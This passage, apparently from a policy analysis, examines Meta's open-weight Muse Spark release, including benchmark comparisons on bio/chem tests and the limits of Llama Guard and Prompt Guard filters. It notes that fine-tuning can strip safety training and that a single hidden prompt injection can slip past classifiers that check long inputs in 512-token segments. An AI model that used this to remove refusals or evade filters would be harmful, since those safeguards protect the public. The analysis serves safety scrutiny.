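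This argument holds that dangerous uses are easier to resist if many people have capable AI than if a few do. Unlike the argument about systems and filters, it doesn't depend on every user having a filter or on the model continuing to refuse dangerous requests. It is probably strongest for computer security, where a company can use the same model to find and repair its own weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. It is harder to apply to biological weapons, the kind of danger for which Muse Spark received its high rating, because giving everyone else the same model does not make them immune.

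Balancing power also doesn't require open weights. A company can give millions of people access to a model through an app or a paid service and still keep the filters on its own servers. Zuckerberg seems to accept this. According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he said in September that it was "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models and not release them, but he did not commit Meta to opening everything. His complaint was about models that the public can't use at all, so by that standard a closed Muse Wonder sold to businesses counts as a release.

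The Irish Times also reports that Zuckerberg thought the laboratory that built a model should be responsible for making it safe. In 2024 Meta had called safe deployment a responsibility shared by everyone in the ecosystem. Zuckerberg was answering a question about whether AI might cause mass destruction, so he may not have meant to revise the company's view of deployers' responsibility. If he did mean his answer to apply to open models, the laboratory would have to do its safety work before release, while it still controls the weights.

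### Muse Spark Open

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model that people can run at home on two high-end Apple desktops with a combined terabyte of memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would need about 1.6 terabytes, so those machines must run a compressed version.

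Meta writes in the announcement that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that "for that reason" it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training after the main training. This is one of Meta's clearest public admissions that a downloadable model needs safety work that a hosted one doesn't. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, describes the extra training as suited to use outside Meta's own services, where the company's controls don't apply.

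The extra training probably helps deployers who don't modify the model, particularly those who run no filter. Whether it also helps against tampering depends on how Meta did it. If Meta used more examples of refusals, the 2023 studies and later comparisons suggest that fine-tuning would undo the training. Meta doesn't claim in the announcement that the training resists fine-tuning.

PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) encourages developers to fine-tune the model and announces support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning using the program TorchTitan. As with Llama 2, a company that fine-tunes the model for good reasons may weaken its refusals without noticing.

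Deliberately tampering with Muse Spark Open should cost more than it did with Llama 2, because the new model has nearly twelve times as many weights as the largest Llama 2 model, and training normally takes more memory than running a model. The cost will deter some people, but not those who can get a copy that someone else has modified and have the machines to run it.

Several companies, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq, offered the model as a hosted service from the first day. They could filter and monitor as Meta does for Meta AI, but Meta doesn't say in the announcement whether it requires them to. Meta published the weights under its own Muse Model License, with limited commercial terms that let many developers use the model for free.

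### What had changed since April

Meta writes in the announcement that it evaluated Muse Spark Open for the most severe risks and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The announcement doesn't give the model's risk level before safeguards, say whether Meta tested copies that it had fine-tuned to stop refusing, or cite any outside test.

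These omissions matter because Meta had rated both the original Muse Spark and version 1.1 as high risk before safeguards. If version 1.2 was also high risk, the rules from April would have required its safeguards to survive fine-tuning. Meta could have met or avoided that requirement in a few ways.

Further tests may have shown that version 1.2 posed a moderate risk even without safeguards. In April Meta had said only that it could not rule out a material contribution to an attack, and better evidence might overturn that cautious judgment. Meta may also have found a way to make the extra safety training hard to remove, but that would be a considerable advance on anything outside researchers had confirmed, and Meta would probably have said so.

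Another possibility is that Meta changed its rules. For Muse Spark Open, it cites the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which apparently replaced the April framework. The Muse Glimmer card still cited the older framework as late as August. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) also names the new framework as the standard for training, evaluating and releasing the company's most capable models. Neither announcement explains how the new framework's thresholds for open release compare with those of version 2.

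Other companies' models had also improved. The table combines results from Meta's April report and its Muse Glimmer card for six tests of knowledge and laboratory problem-solving in biology and chemistry. Meta used the same tests in both, but may have run them slightly differently.

| Test | Muse Spark, closed | Kimi K3, open | Muse Glimmer, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 54.4% | 58.9% | 41.5% |
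| HPCT | 55.7% | 59.6% | 52.3% |
| VCT | 49.7% | 48.0% | 37.0% |
| WMDP, biology | 88.4% | 89.1% | 86.5% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 85.6% | 84.2% | 75.2% |
| ProtocolQA | 87.3% | 81.9% | 80.2% |

By August, anyone could download Kimi K3, which did about as well on these subjects as the original Muse Spark, the model Meta had kept closed in April. Kimi K3 scored higher on three of the six tests and lower on the other three. On one programming test, it scored 85, compared with 76.4 for Muse Spark Open, according to Arab48.

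If one accepts marginal risk as the measure, this makes the case for opening Muse Spark stronger than it was in April. It is weaker evidence on whether the release was safe. Muse Spark Open was also a later version than the one in the table, so its scores may be higher. Version 2's definition of catastrophic outcomes was also supposed to discount such comparisons.

Another concern is that people could download Muse Spark Open before the full report was out, so any problem that readers of the report find will already be in the downloaded copies.

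### Llama Guard and Prompt Guard alongside Muse

Meta kept its safeguard models in 2026 but gave them a much smaller role. In the April framework, Meta writes that it deploys LlamaFirewall to detect prompt injection and similar risks, and links to Prompt Guard 2. On Meta's developer site, the menu on the *Muse Spark 1.3* page still lists Llama Protections, the collection that includes Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, under "Safety".

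So a developer who looks for a filter on Meta's site can find one. But Meta doesn't name any of these tools in the Muse Glimmer card or in the announcement of Muse Spark Open, where people downloading the models are most likely to look. When Meta released Llama 3 and Llama 4, it also released new safeguard models and told developers to use them.

Deployers can use the old filters with the new models, since Llama Guard can check a conversation regardless of which model produced it. However, Llama Guard 4 covers eight languages, while Meta trained Muse Glimmer on text from more than 100. Llama Guard 4 can also check only text and images, while Muse Spark Open accepts audio and video as well, according to Arab48. A deployer would have to transcribe a recording before filtering it, and the filter would miss anything the transcript left out.

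Long inputs are a problem for Prompt Guard. Muse Spark Open can take in a million tokens at once, and Prompt Guard reads 512 at a time, so scanning a full input means checking about 1,950 segments. Suppose that the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless segment in a thousand and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm would then be

$$1 - 0.999^{1950} \approx 0.86$$

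An agent that stopped at every flag would rarely finish a long set of documents, even if all of them were harmless. The deployer could ignore isolated flags, but an attacker might need only one hidden instruction.

On a home computer, memory is the tighter limit. Meta says the smaller build of Muse Glimmer takes up about 17 of the 24 gigabytes on its target graphics card, or 19 if it also reads images. Llama Guard 4 would need about 24 gigabytes by itself at 16 bits per weight. Meta's 440-megabyte version of Llama Guard for phones would fit easily, but it is less accurate and checks only text.
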